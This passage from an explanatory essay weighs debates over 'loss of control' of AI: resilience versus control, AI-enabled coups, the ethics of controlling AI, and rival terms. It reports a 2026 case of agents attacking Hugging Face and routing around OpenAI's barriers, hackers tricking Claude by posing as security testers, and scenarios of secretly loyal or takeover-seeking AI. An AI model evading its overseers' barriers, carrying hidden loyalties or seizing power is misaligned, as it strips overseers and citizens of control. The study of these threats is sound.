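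They preferred resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on one barrier. Governments could limit nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the basic methods of building AI are widely known and rival states can catch up within months. They did not reject every restriction, and thought that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They called controls on chip exports a modest step.

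### The replies, and the events of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid progress, gives the fullest reply. It argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis detector while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own, as 76% of doctors did in one study the group cites. The group is most concerned about AI companies, followed by governments and armed forces.

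The two sides disagree less about control than their titles suggest. AI Futures Project agrees that audits and monitoring are valuable while AI is near human ability, and that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak, but it doubts that they would work on a much more capable system. It contrasts ordinary computer security, where a company can usually trust its own spam filter, with espionage, where even an intelligence agency with excellent security has to worry that an employee is working for the enemy. The main source of the disagreement is the group's forecast that AI will start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment of takeoff.

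They also disagree about how to treat a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, because further research could show that its true probability is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts also vary widely for nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider speculative. It adds that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions. The distinction between speculative and other risks is a good reason to fund research but not to delay all preparation, since a government that needed eight years to build a defence against asteroids could not wait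 for the last measurement.

The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. Isolation failed at OpenAI in July largely through ordinary mistakes, and ordinary measures such as revoking credentials helped to end the attack. Both facts support Narayanan and Kapoor. But the agents found a second route after OpenAI closed the first, and the user was an AI company that had removed its usual safeguards, the kind of user the AI Futures Project worries about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", so the case is hard to treat as a failure of isolation alone.

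The incidents make it unreasonable to rely on companies to apply ordinary controls voluntarily. They don't show whether well-run audits and monitors could control a system much more capable than its overseers, because no such system was involved and OpenAI's monitoring was not well run.

Some researchers who fear the worst cases recommend similar measures. Stix and colleagues advise giving an AI system only the permissions its task needs. Security engineers call this rule least privilege, and Narayanan and Kapoor also invoke it. But Stix and colleagues are less hopeful than Narayanan and Kapoor. They think society is very unlikely to avoid a threat of loss of control forever, because even perfectly aligned systems may sometimes malfunction.

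### When the machine obeys

Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing on criminal misuse. An email asking an accountant to pay an attached invoice may be honest or fraudulent, and a model asked to draft it often lacks the context to distinguish the two. They therefore place the main defence outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. In such a fraud, the criminal has full control of the AI system and gets the result he asked for.

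In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations, tricking it by pretending to be security testers. The hackers directed the system successfully, so the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control would exclude the case, as it would exclude a stolen agent. Anthropic did, arguably, lose control of how people used its product.

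Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined a much larger danger of this kind in 2025, when they asked how a small group could use AI to seize a country. The three researchers identified several ways in which AI could remove the need for soldiers and officials to cooperate, which helped to defeat the Moscow plotters of 1991:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
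- Someone inside an AI company could train systems to serve her secretly, and these could pass the loyalty on to the systems they helped to build.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable AI, and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

If a system were secretly loyal to someone other than the ministry that bought it, this would look like loss of control to the ministry, although whoever the system secretly served would still control it. In the other two cases, the systems might do what their official owners wanted throughout. The citizens would lose control of their government to other people, and it would not help them if the ruler could always switch the systems off.

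Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed that developers train systems to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the strongest systems. The first proposal conflicts only partly with safety researchers' wish for machines that accept correction. A general has less control over an AI that refuses orders, but a system can refuse to fire on a crowd and still allow people to switch it off. Someone still has to decide who may retrain the system, because a general who can retrain it can remove the refusal.

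The two dangers may also increase each other. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who seize power through AI have to trust it with that power, and can't easily use other people to check it. If the AI systems had hidden aims of their own, the plotters would have done most of the work of seizing power for them. The comment adds that if the systems gave power back to the person who had ordered the coup, that would be some evidence that alignment was working.

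### Is it always good to control an AI?

Less control would be better in a coup of this kind. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Nyholm (2022) more generally questions the view, held by writers such as Bostrom and Russell, that control over AI is good and losing it is bad. Outside AI, people admire self-control but condemn anyone who tries to control another adult completely.

Nyholm lists several aspects of control. A person has more control over a thing if it follows her values or instructions, if she understands it, if she can monitor it, if she can intervene, and if she can change or stop it. Different people may have different kinds of control over an AI system, so many people may each have a little control without anyone having much.

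Nyholm thinks that whether this control is good in itself depends on how the AI relates to the person who controls it. When someone uses AI to pursue her own goals, it may extend her agency, so controlling it is a form of self-control. He applies the same idea to groups, such as a military unit that keeps its weapons in check. But complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human being could symbolise control over a person. He objects mainly to this symbolism, not to any wrong done to the robot, because he doubts that robots will have minds like ours.

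This leads to what Nyholm calls a control dilemma, since a humanlike robot might be unsafe without control, but controlling it might be distasteful. He would prefer to avoid building humanlike robots unless there is a strong reason. The robot Elon Musk announced in 2021 was supposed to be weak enough to overpower and slow enough to outrun, and Nyholm saw no need for it to have a human shape.

Daniela Vacek replied in 2023 that people should want what Chin and colleagues call "limited yet considerable control" over AI, rather than complete control. Complete control would defeat the purpose of a machine that is supposed to work things out for itself. She also denied that controlling another person is always wrong, because the acceptable limits depend on the role. A parent may stop a child from hurting somebody, and an employer may check that her staff are doing their jobs but may not control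 their religion.

Vacek's answer removes most of the dilemma for AI agents that book travel or write software, since they have no human form. It would be less comforting if AI systems had minds that mattered morally, because an AI system, unlike an employee, can't resign. Her idea of limits also applies to coups. An officer has considerable control over his soldiers but no right to order them to arrest a parliament, and people could set similar limits on what he may order a machine to do.

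### The rival terms

Several terms that compete with "loss of control" describe different things. Misalignment is about a system's aims. "Rogue AI" has no agreed definition, but usually means an AI system that acts on its own against human direction. A takeover is a seizure of power, normally by AI, though people can carry one out too. Disempowerment is the result for those who lose influence. Chin and colleagues cite three forms of it that the philosopher Adam Bales described in 2024: domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's ability to get what they need; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the main part in deciding humanity's future.

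| Case | Loss of control | Misalignment | Rogue AI | Takeover | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, under broad definitions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A stop command fails to reach a purchasing agent | Yes, under broad definitions | No, a malfunction | No | No | No |
| A thief directs an obedient system | Not for the thief | Only from the developer's side | No | No | No |
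| Institutions gradually stop needing people | Yes, passive | Disputed | No | No | Yes |
| A few officials seize power with obedient AI | Only for everyone else | Not from the officials' side | No | Yes, by people | Yes, for everyone else |
| An AI system permanently shuts people out of power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last case fits every term, and nobody has observed it. People who have that case in mind can use the terms interchangeably without noticing, which leads to misunderstandings with people who are thinking of the thief or the officials. "Misalignment" is the most useful term for a developer looking for a cause, but it also covers an assistant that flatters its user and does not cover the failed stop command. "Disempowerment" focuses on the people affected, which makes it the best term for gradual loss and for coups, but it is too strong for a purchasing agent that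 runs for forty minutes.

"Loss of control" covers some part of almost every case, so it is a useful heading for a law or a research field but a poor way to identify a specific problem. "Active loss of control" comes closer to what safety researchers think is special about advanced AI, because it requires a system that works against its overseers. But it doesn't distinguish one agent that evades a monitor from thousands of copies that plan together. A full sentence identifies the problem more precisely than any of the terms. For example, "OpenAI lost control of agents that kept finding ways around its barriers" and "citizens lost control of their government to officials with obedient machines" describe two different problems.
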